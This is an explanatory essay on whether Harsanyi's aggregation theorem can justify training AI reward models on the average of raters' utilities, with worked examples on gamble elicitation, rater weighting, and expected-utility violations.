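Noisy comparisons can distinguish between the two scales. If the full range from 0 to 1 corresponds to five units of Bradley-Terry reward, Rosa would be expected to choose the formal letter over the friendly one 88% of the time on the first scale and 96% on the second. But these percentages identify the utility required for Harsanyi's theorem only if her errors follow the Bradley-Terry model and she also chooses between gambles according to that utility.

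Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason to train models on a population's average utility. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities cover definite outcomes, while the theorem uses utilities over lotteries. Yet their training objective averages these utilities over a model's random responses, which form a lottery. They therefore need the missing assumption about gambles, or an equivalent one.

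### Keeping the raters apart

Developers usually fit one reward to everyone's comparisons, which can also rank options differently from their average utility, even if each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the first option has utility 1 for the majority and −10 for the minority, and the second has utility 0 for everyone, the first option's average utility is −2.3. But people choose it 51% of the time, so its fitted reward is slightly above zero. The reward stays above zero however much worse the option becomes for the minority.

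They also prove, for normally distributed differences between responses, that the standard fit gives a person less weight the more predictable her choices are, so the people who care most can get the least weight. The weight is the average of P × (1 − P), where P is her probability of choosing one response over the other. For a single pair, this is 0.20 if P is 0.73 and 0.02 if P is 0.98.

Pooling raters' gamble answers would cause a similar error. Suppose two raters share Rosa's utility of 0.9 for B and one has Jon's 0.3, so the average is 0.7. If each rater's reward gap between A and C is 10 units, their combined choices between B and the standard gamble split evenly when the chance of A is about 79%. A developer who took 0.79 as u(B) would overestimate the average by about 0.09.

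The developer should therefore record who gave each answer and estimate each rater's utilities separately, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between raters. Separate estimates take a lot of rater time. On the earlier assumptions about speed and noise, 16 well-placed gambles per response would take each rater about 24 minutes.

### What gambles supply and what they leave open

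If a rater's preferences follow expected utility theory, her gamble answers determine her utility up to its zero point and unit, which is all the first premise requires. The theorem also assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities. Stated odds ensure this only for the draw itself, so Rosa and Jon may still disagree about how often a patient who gets B takes the pill anyway.

The developer can satisfy the second premise by ranking policies by their expected reward. (The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model isn't linear in the probabilities, but it serves to limit training rather than to rank responses.) Some critics reject this premise for a planner. Suppose Rosa and another user would gain equally from an excellent answer, but only one of them can get it. A planner who maximises the equally weighted sum of their gains is indifferent between always favouring Rosa and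 tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin is fairer in such cases.

Gamble answers don't determine how much weight each person's utilities should get in the sum. If Jon's weight in the cover-letter example falls to half of Rosa's, the formal letter has the higher weighted sum, 1.25 to 1.1. Multiplying all of Jon's utilities by 0.5 has the same effect on the sum and changes none of his choices, so answers to more gambles between letters couldn't show which weight is right.

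The same is true of large groups. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two equally large populations choosing between options a and b. In the first, 90% of people prefer a, and in the second, 70% prefer b. If every preference has a strength of 1, a has the higher total utility. If the second population's preferences are three times as strong, b has the higher total, although the choice data would be identical.

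Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining an observer who chooses between social arrangements with an equal chance of being each member of society. This argument still requires a common unit for different people's utilities. A developer could ask raters such a question directly: "Would you rather face an equal chance of being Rosa or Jon if both get the formal letter, or if both get the friendly one?" But the answer would show how that rater compares Rosa's interests with Jon's, and another rater could compare them differently.

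A simpler convention is to set each person's worst response at 0 and best at 1. This gives someone who barely cares how a letter is worded the same range as someone whose job depends on it. The developer could instead give more weight to people with more at stake, but would have to defend that judgment on other grounds.

### Does a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measure welfare?

Suppose Rosa's gamble answers give her utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for the three letters. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers need not measure how well off a person is, and John Weymark later formalised the objection. Rosa may choose the friendly letter over an even chance of the other two because she dislikes risk, even if it does her less than half as much good as the formal one. The last column of the table shows total welfare if Rosa's welfare is the square of her utility and Jon's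 welfare equals his utility. In that case, the formal letter produces the most welfare, but the friendly letter has the highest sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that the objection treats vNM theory as ordinal, while utilitarianism needs cardinal utility. Gambles supply the ratios of utility gaps that rankings lack, but only on a scale where each lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. Squaring the expected utility of every lottery gives another scale that ranks all lotteries correctly but doesn't meet this condition. On the squared scale, an even chance of the formal or the vague letter would score 0.25, although its outcomes' scores of 1 and 0 average 0.5. Expected utility theory picks out the scale on which averaging works, and Sen and Weymark ask why that scale should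 measure welfare.

In 1953, before Sen's objection, Harsanyi wrote of a "close affinity" between the cardinal utility of welfare economics and that of choices involving risk, in a passage that Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey quote. Greaves defends him more fully. She argues that the early utilitarians had no precise scale of well-being in mind, and that several ways of turning a person's ranking into a scale would have fitted what they meant, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one and ask what followed. On this view, he didn't confuse vNM utility with some other definite quantity, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word.

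Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead add assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can count as utilitarian. They regard Harsanyi's argument as incomplete but not flawed.

A developer can use the theorem without settling this dispute, because its premises concern preferences. Ignoring Rosa's attitude to risk could also mean overruling a unanimous preference. Suppose only Rosa will receive a letter, and she prefers the friendly letter to an even chance of the formal or the vague one. A planner who maximises the average of her squared numbers would choose the gamble, because it is worth 0.5 and the friendly letter is worth 0.36. Nobody else is affected, so the planner would be overruling the preference of everyone involved. Someone who thinks welfare matters more than people's attitudes to risk might accept that.

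Experiments can help show how often the two scales differ. In the earlier experiment with money, students' direct judgments of strength of preference agreed on average with their gamble answers once those answers were corrected for probability weighting. If strength of preference is a good guide to welfare, this agreement is some evidence that a corrected vNM utility is one too. Nobody has tested whether the judgments and gamble answers also agree for chatbot responses.

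### The theorem in AI research

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI researchers use the theorem, citing, for example, a 2017 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In this use, the AI system takes the planner's place and must prefer one option to another whenever everyone it serves does. Skalse and Abate's earlier result about combining several rewards into one is a version of the theorem for reinforcement learning.

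Pitis applies the theorem to agents that serve people or goals with different attitudes to time. In one example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 a day, and its value falls by only 10% a day. Adding the two gives 1.00 for always playing, 3.00 for always working and 3.20 for playing once and then always working. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the calculation is the same every day, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the three plans.

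Pitis proves that no reward based only on the current state and action can avoid this problem for all combinations of time preferences while satisfying the theorem's premises. Letting the reward depend on the agent's history solves the problem, but requires one extra parameter per goal. A developer who adds up raters' utilities for long agent tasks may therefore need a more complicated reward even if every gamble answer is accurate.

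Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, and they object that developers often collect other kinds of preferences. Annotators usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as harmlessness, and a sum of those judgments may not reflect anyone's welfare. Even when users report preferences about their own welfare, adding them up can leave out other people. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, the sum ignores the copyright holders, who Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest might deserve a veto.

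Gamble questions don't remove this objection, because they make the measurement more precise without changing what is measured. Rosa and Jon aren't taking warfarin, so their answers are opinions about what is good for a patient. The weighted sum pools those opinions without weighing one person's interests against another's. To measure people's own interests, the developer would have to ask users about responses to their own requests, as in the gamble over cover letters.

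### When the planner respects unanimity only approximately

A trained reward model will sometimes rank two lotteries against the raters' unanimous preference because it fits their answers imperfectly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if such violations are small, the planner's utility stays close to a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone finds lottery x at least as good as lottery y, the planner's utility for x is no more than ε below that for y. Nascimento proves that this holds exactly when the planner's utility is within ε/2 of a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with no negative weights.

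In the warfarin example, the planner should have valued D at 0.8. If the planner values it at 0.7, the largest contradiction is 0.1, because both raters think D is as good as an even chance of A or B, which the planner values at 0.8. There should then be a weighted sum within 0.05 of the planner's utility. Giving each rater a weight of 0.5 and subtracting 0.05 produces one:

| Response | Planner | Weighted sum minus 0.05 | Difference |
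|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The guarantee is useless if ε is as large as the planner's range of utilities. Nascimento illustrates this with an example from Weymark in which two people have opposite preferences. One cares only about getting the first of three outcomes and the other only about avoiding it, so both are indifferent between the second and the third. If the planner values the third at 1 and the others at 0, ε is 1 and no useful approximation exists. If the planner instead values the second at 0.9, ε falls to 0.1 and a weighted sum comes within 0.05 of the planner's utilities.

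The result allows departures only from unanimity and still assumes that every rater and the planner satisfy the expected utility axioms exactly. Even a close approximation can choose differently from the planner when two options are nearly tied. With errors of up to 0.05 in each direction, it is guaranteed to rank two options as the planner does only if their utilities differ by more than 0.1.

A developer could estimate ε by finding pairs of lotteries on which all raters agree and recording how far the reward model contradicts them. The largest contradiction in a sample gives only a lower bound on ε, because unchecked pairs may contain a larger one.

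## What happens to Harsanyi's theorem when raters violate expected utility?

Suppose every rater makes the usual common-ratio choices. They prefer B for certain to an 80% chance of A, but prefer a 20% chance of A to a 25% chance of B, where each gamble otherwise gives C. A planner who respects unanimous preferences must make both choices too, but no one who follows expected utility can. If U(A) = 1 and U(C) = 0, the first choice requires U(B) > 0.8 and the second requires U(B) < 0.8.

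No choice of weights on the raters avoids the problem, because the argument doesn't involve adding their utilities. Requiring only Pareto indifference doesn't avoid it either. Suppose every rater finds B exactly as good as a 90% chance of A, and a 25% chance of B exactly as good as an 18.75% chance of A. The planner would then need U(B) to be both 0.9 and 0.75.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every rater's preferences satisfy expected utility, so it doesn't apply when some raters' preferences violate it. The developer then has to stop treating the raters' choices as their preferences, let the planner violate expected utility, or stop requiring the planner to follow the raters' unanimous preferences over gambles.

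### Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

If raters regard their violations as mistakes, the developer can correct those mistakes and add up the corrected utilities. Leonard Savage took this view of his own choices. When Allais questioned him at a conference in Paris in 1952, his answers violated expected utility. Savage later reversed his preference and wrote that he had corrected an error.

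In the 1960s, researchers began to test whether other people would do the same. *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) describes an experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon in which business people made their choices, read arguments for both sides and then discussed them with the experimenter. They moved towards the independence axiom, but the experimenter may have persuaded them. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with another round of choices. People who had followed expected utility read an argument for Allais's choices, and people who had violated it read an argument for Savage's axiom. In the final round, 17 of 29 people chose as Allais predicted. When a different group rated the arguments before choosing, their ratings favoured one side and their choices favoured the other.

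That experiment was small and its gambles were hypothetical. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid 110 people, mostly students, according to their decisions. They first showed each person a set of rules, including the independence axiom, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. The set also included the opposite of each axiom, to detect people who would accept any rule. Most people (83%) chose independence, and 14% chose its opposite.

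Everyone then chose between specific lotteries, and 75% of those who had selected independence violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule next to the conflicting choices and let them change either, both or neither. They later repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. The table shows what people did about each violation of a rule they had selected:

| Response | Independence, laboratory | Independence, online | Opposite rule, online |
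|---|---|---|---|
| Kept both the rule and the choices | 47% | 40% | 41% |
| Gave up the rule | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Other changes | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Across six axioms, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of violations, which is the paper's headline figure. For independence, they did so in about a third. Online participants were just as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite rule, which makes little sense as a principle. Some of the revisions may therefore show only that people like to be consistent with a rule they have already picked.

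Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found that people treated violations of transitivity as mistakes, as well as violations of the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. They found no evidence that people treated violations of independence as mistakes, but this doesn't show that people violated it deliberately. Independence involves mixtures of lotteries, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

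The online data give some reason to doubt that more careful thinkers favor the independence axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people puzzles that test whether they check a tempting wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and gave up the axiom in 17%. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%.

Most violations look intentional in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the real axioms look better by comparison, and let everyone revise, including people who had rejected an axiom from the start. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each option would pay on the same draw. They tested branch independence, the rule that if two lotteries have the same chance of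 the same payoff, changing that payoff in the same way in both shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Allais's common-consequence problem tests the same idea. Only 40% of the 237 people in the main analysis wanted branch independence to determine their choices.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Across four axioms, about 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. But people may also reject an axiom they don't understand, and the display drew attention to possible regret. Other studies that Herweg and colleagues cite found that people become more consistent with expected utility when they reconsider their choices.

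The evidence supports correcting some raters' answers, but not assuming that every violation is a mistake. A developer could show each rater her conflicting answers, give her an argument for each side and let her revise, which also avoids having to guess which answer was wrong. A rater who makes both common-ratio choices can become consistent by switching to the 80% chance of A, which puts u(B) below 0.8, or to the 25% chance of B, which puts u(B) above 0.8. A developer who used a correction formula would be making this choice for her.

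### The case against correcting people's choices

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised attempts to recover people's "true" preferences by removing psychological distortions. They argued that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences would emerge if nothing interfered. Psychology gives little reason to think such an agent exists. If Rosa's answers depend on how the developer asks the question, there may be no context-free value of u(B) to recover.

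Allais thought his choices needed no correction. Mongin explains that Allais presented his problems as a challenge to expected utility as a theory of rational choice, since most people at the conference already accepted that it didn't describe real behaviour. His choices meet all three of his conditions for a rational person, who must have consistent rankings, use objective probabilities where they exist and prefer a lottery that gives a better chance of better outcomes.

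Allais also argued that a prudent person may value certainty when it is available and accept more risk when neither option is safe. More generally, he argued that the value of one chance can depend on the others. For example, the value of an 11% chance of 100 million francs can depend on whether the other 89% also pays 100 million or pays nothing. Mongin concludes that such reasons can defend Allais's choices against the charge of irrationality, but don't by themselves show that choosing by expected utility is irrational.

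The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a more precise defence in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In her theory, a rational person has utilities, probabilities and a function r that describes how much she cares about a given chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with a chance p of A and C otherwise,

value = u(C) + r(p) × (u(A) − u(C))

Suppose r gives 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26 for chances of 80%, 25% and 20%, the weights from Tversky and Kahneman's formula. A rater with u(B) = 0.7 then makes both common-ratio choices. She values B at 0.7 and an 80% chance of A at 0.61, but a 25% chance of B at only 0.20 and a 20% chance of A at 0.26. The arithmetic is the same as for probability weighting, but on Buchak's account the rater hasn't misjudged any probability, so removing r from her choices between gambles would remove part of what she wants.

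Pitis accepts a narrower correction, in which a planner with better information could replace people's beliefs with its own and work out what they would then prefer. This would give everyone the shared probabilities that the theorem needs. It may be reasonable when a rater doesn't know how often an agent's command destroys files, but it is harder to justify when she knows the odds and still dislikes the risk.

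One can instead keep the independence axiom and describe the outcomes more fully. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) lets the value of an outcome depend on what the other options would have produced. A user who gets C after turning down B may regret her choice, and so be worse off than a user who gets C when B wasn't available.

As a simple illustration, suppose utility falls by five times the square of any shortfall from what the other option would have given. Let A, B and C be worth 1, 0.7 and 0 before regret, and let the two options' outcomes be independent. Then

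B for certain: 0.7 − 5 × 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.34

80% chance of A: 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.31

She therefore chooses B. In the long-shot question, the same calculation gives −0.60 for the 25% chance of B and −0.29 for the 20% chance of A, so she chooses the chance of A.

Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if each outcome includes the results of the options not chosen. The same preferences can violate independence if outcomes include only what actually happened. Harsanyi's theorem could apply to the fuller outcomes, but the developer would need a reward for each combination of a response and its alternatives instead of one for each response.

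She would also need to know how the options' results are related, such as how often one model would have helped a patient whom another model harmed. Koch and colleagues point out that she generally can't learn this from separate data on each option. A chatbot user never sees what another model would have told her, so it is doubtful whether a rater's regret about a described gamble should affect how the chatbot behaves.

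### Letting the planner depart from expected utility

If all the raters share the common-ratio preferences, the planner can avoid the contradiction by adopting those preferences, but then it can't be an ordinary maximiser of average reward.

Such a planner may also change its mind as it learns more. Suppose a faulty filter replaces a model's answer with C 75% of the time. Before knowing whether the filter will act, the planner compares a 25% chance of B with a 20% chance of A and prefers the model that gambles. Once it learns that the filter hasn't acted, it compares B for certain with an 80% chance of A and prefers the cautious model. Defenders of expected utility treat such reversals as irrational. Mongin describes a reply by the economist Mark Machina, who held that not all the principles about choice over time behind this argument are sound.

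In a 2020 paper, *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas proved that much of Harsanyi's approach survives without expected utility. They start from a single ranking of the prospects a person could face, which also covers comparisons between people. It need not satisfy independence, continuity or even completeness. They then make three main assumptions about the planner:

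- The planner is indifferent between two options if each person faces the same prospect under both.
- If everyone is sure to end up equally well off, the planner ranks the options as an individual would.
- It doesn't matter which person gets which result, including when the results are part of a lottery.

For a fixed population, these assumptions imply that the planner ranks each option as an individual would rank an equal chance of being each person. If the individual ranking satisfies expected utility, this gives Harsanyi's sum with equal weights. Otherwise, the planner's ranking violates expected utility in the same way the individual's does.

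However, this planner can overrule people's unanimous preferences. Suppose Rosa is one of four patients who all have the common-ratio preferences. The first option gives her B for certain, and the second gives her an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. The other three patients get C either way. Someone with an equal chance of being each patient would have a 25% chance of B under the first option and a 20% chance of A under the second, with C otherwise. The planner therefore gives Rosa the gamble, although she prefers B for certain and nobody else is affected. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their other assumptions, adding the usual unanimity condition is essentially equivalent to adding independence.

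Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Philippe Mongin had found a similar obstacle in their 2004 paper *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*. They divided the future into possible states without assuming expected utility. They required the planner to respect each person's ranking of her own prospects, and also to prefer an option that is better for the group in every state.

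The possible results form a table with a row for each person and a column for each state. The planner's judgment must be separable by row, because each person's prospect counts as a unit, and by column, because each state's result for the group does too. If preferences are continuous and the possible results vary enough, the planner's value must therefore be a sum with one term for each cell. Each person's value for her own prospect must then also be a sum over states, so how she values a result in one state can't depend on what happens in another. This rules out rank-dependent probability weighting and Allais's complementarity, so much of expected utility follows even when it isn't assumed.

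### Respecting unanimity only for definite outcomes

The developer could instead keep expected utility for the planner and require the planner to follow unanimous preferences only between definite responses. If everyone ranks A above B and B above C, the planner must do the same, but U(B) can be anywhere between U(C) and U(A). The common-ratio choices then no longer constrain the planner, so they cause no contradiction.

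Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't survive this change. The planner's utility for a response x can now have the form

U(x) = F(u1(x), …, un(x))

where F is any function that rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody's falls. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition, but so does a sum of square roots. Pitis discusses theorems, going back to the economist Gérard Debreu, in which further assumptions make the planner add up the individual utilities after transforming them by a power. If the transformation isn't linear, the planner isn't adding von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities in Harsanyi's sense.

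Suppose Rosa and Jon need a single summary of a report. Rosa wants it short and Jon wants it long:

| Summary | Rosa | Jon | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.34 |

If Rosa and Jon both follow expected utility, each prefers a coin toss between the short and long summaries, worth 0.5, to the medium one. A planner who adds up their utilities agrees, but one who adds up the square roots chooses the medium summary, against both their preferences. Some people would welcome this because the medium summary treats Rosa and Jon equally. But the developer has to choose square roots based on their own view of fairness, since unanimity over definite outcomes doesn't favour square roots over a plain sum.

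It may be better to respect unanimity over gambles approximately. Nascimento's result about approximate unanimity doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every rater follows expected utility, but the earlier example suggests how large the errors might be. Everyone's answers in that example implied that U(B) was 0.9 in one question and 0.75 in the other. If the planner sets U(B) at 0.87, it will sometimes choose a gamble over B although everyone prefers B, but the gamble will fall short of the raters' common indifference point by at most 0.03. In the long-shot question, the planner will value the 25% chance of B at 0.2175 instead of 0.1875, also an error of 0.03. A developer might accept errors of this size, although 0.03 is a larger share of what is at stake in the long-shot question.

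### Two raters with different probability weighting

Correcting raters' utilities matters in practice only if it changes which response or policy the planner chooses. In the earlier cover-letter example, Rosa valued the formal letter at 1, the friendly letter at 0.6 and the vague letter at 0, while Jon valued them at 0.5, 1 and 0. Suppose these are their utilities without probability weighting.

Rosa takes probabilities at face value, so she finds the friendly letter as good as a 60% chance of the formal one. Jon weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains. He finds the formal letter as good as a 65% chance of the friendly one, because a 65% chance has a weight of about 0.50 for him. The planner gives both people equal weight:

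| How the developer reads the answers | Formal letter | Friendly letter |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects only Jon's | 1 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 0.60 + 1 = 1.60 |
| Takes both at face value | 1 + 0.65 = 1.65 | 0.60 + 1 = 1.60 |
| Corrects both with Jon's weights | 1 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 0.47 + 1 = 1.47 |

The friendly letter is better by 0.10, but a developer who uses the answers uncorrected chooses the formal one. A developer who applies the same correction to both people also chooses the formal letter, because the correction lowers Rosa's estimated utility for the friendly letter even though her answers weren't distorted.

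If Rosa weighted probabilities as Jon does, she would say 79% instead of 60%. The uncorrected totals would then be 1.65 for the formal letter and 1.79 for the friendly one, so the developer would choose correctly. The errors change the decision only when one letter's total rises by at least 0.10 more than the other's.

This correction is easier to defend than one that changes how people rank gambles. Both letters are certain, so the planner needs Jon's utility for the formal letter and not his attitude to risk. On Buchak's account, his answer of 65% reflects both, and the utility is still 0.50. Her disagreement with someone who regards the weighting as a mistake matters only when the planner has to choose between uncertain results. (Infante and colleagues' objection still applies, because it questions whether Jon has a stable utility at all.)

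With many raters, differences in weighting may partly cancel out. Suppose half the population shares Rosa's tastes and half shares Jon's, and in each group half the people weight probabilities as Jon does. Adding the two groups' uncorrected averages gives about 1.57 for the formal letter and 1.70 for the friendly one, so the friendly letter still wins. The risk of a wrong ranking is greater if people with one taste also tend to weight probabilities more strongly.

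A distortion that everyone shares can still favour compromises. If Rosa and Jon both weight probabilities by the same formula, each judges the medium summary, with a utility of 0.45, to be as good as a 56% chance of their favourite. The medium summary's correct total is 0.90, but its uncorrected total is 1.11, which is higher than the total of 1 for the short or the long summary. The error doesn't affect the short and long summaries because they are at the ends of both people's scales.
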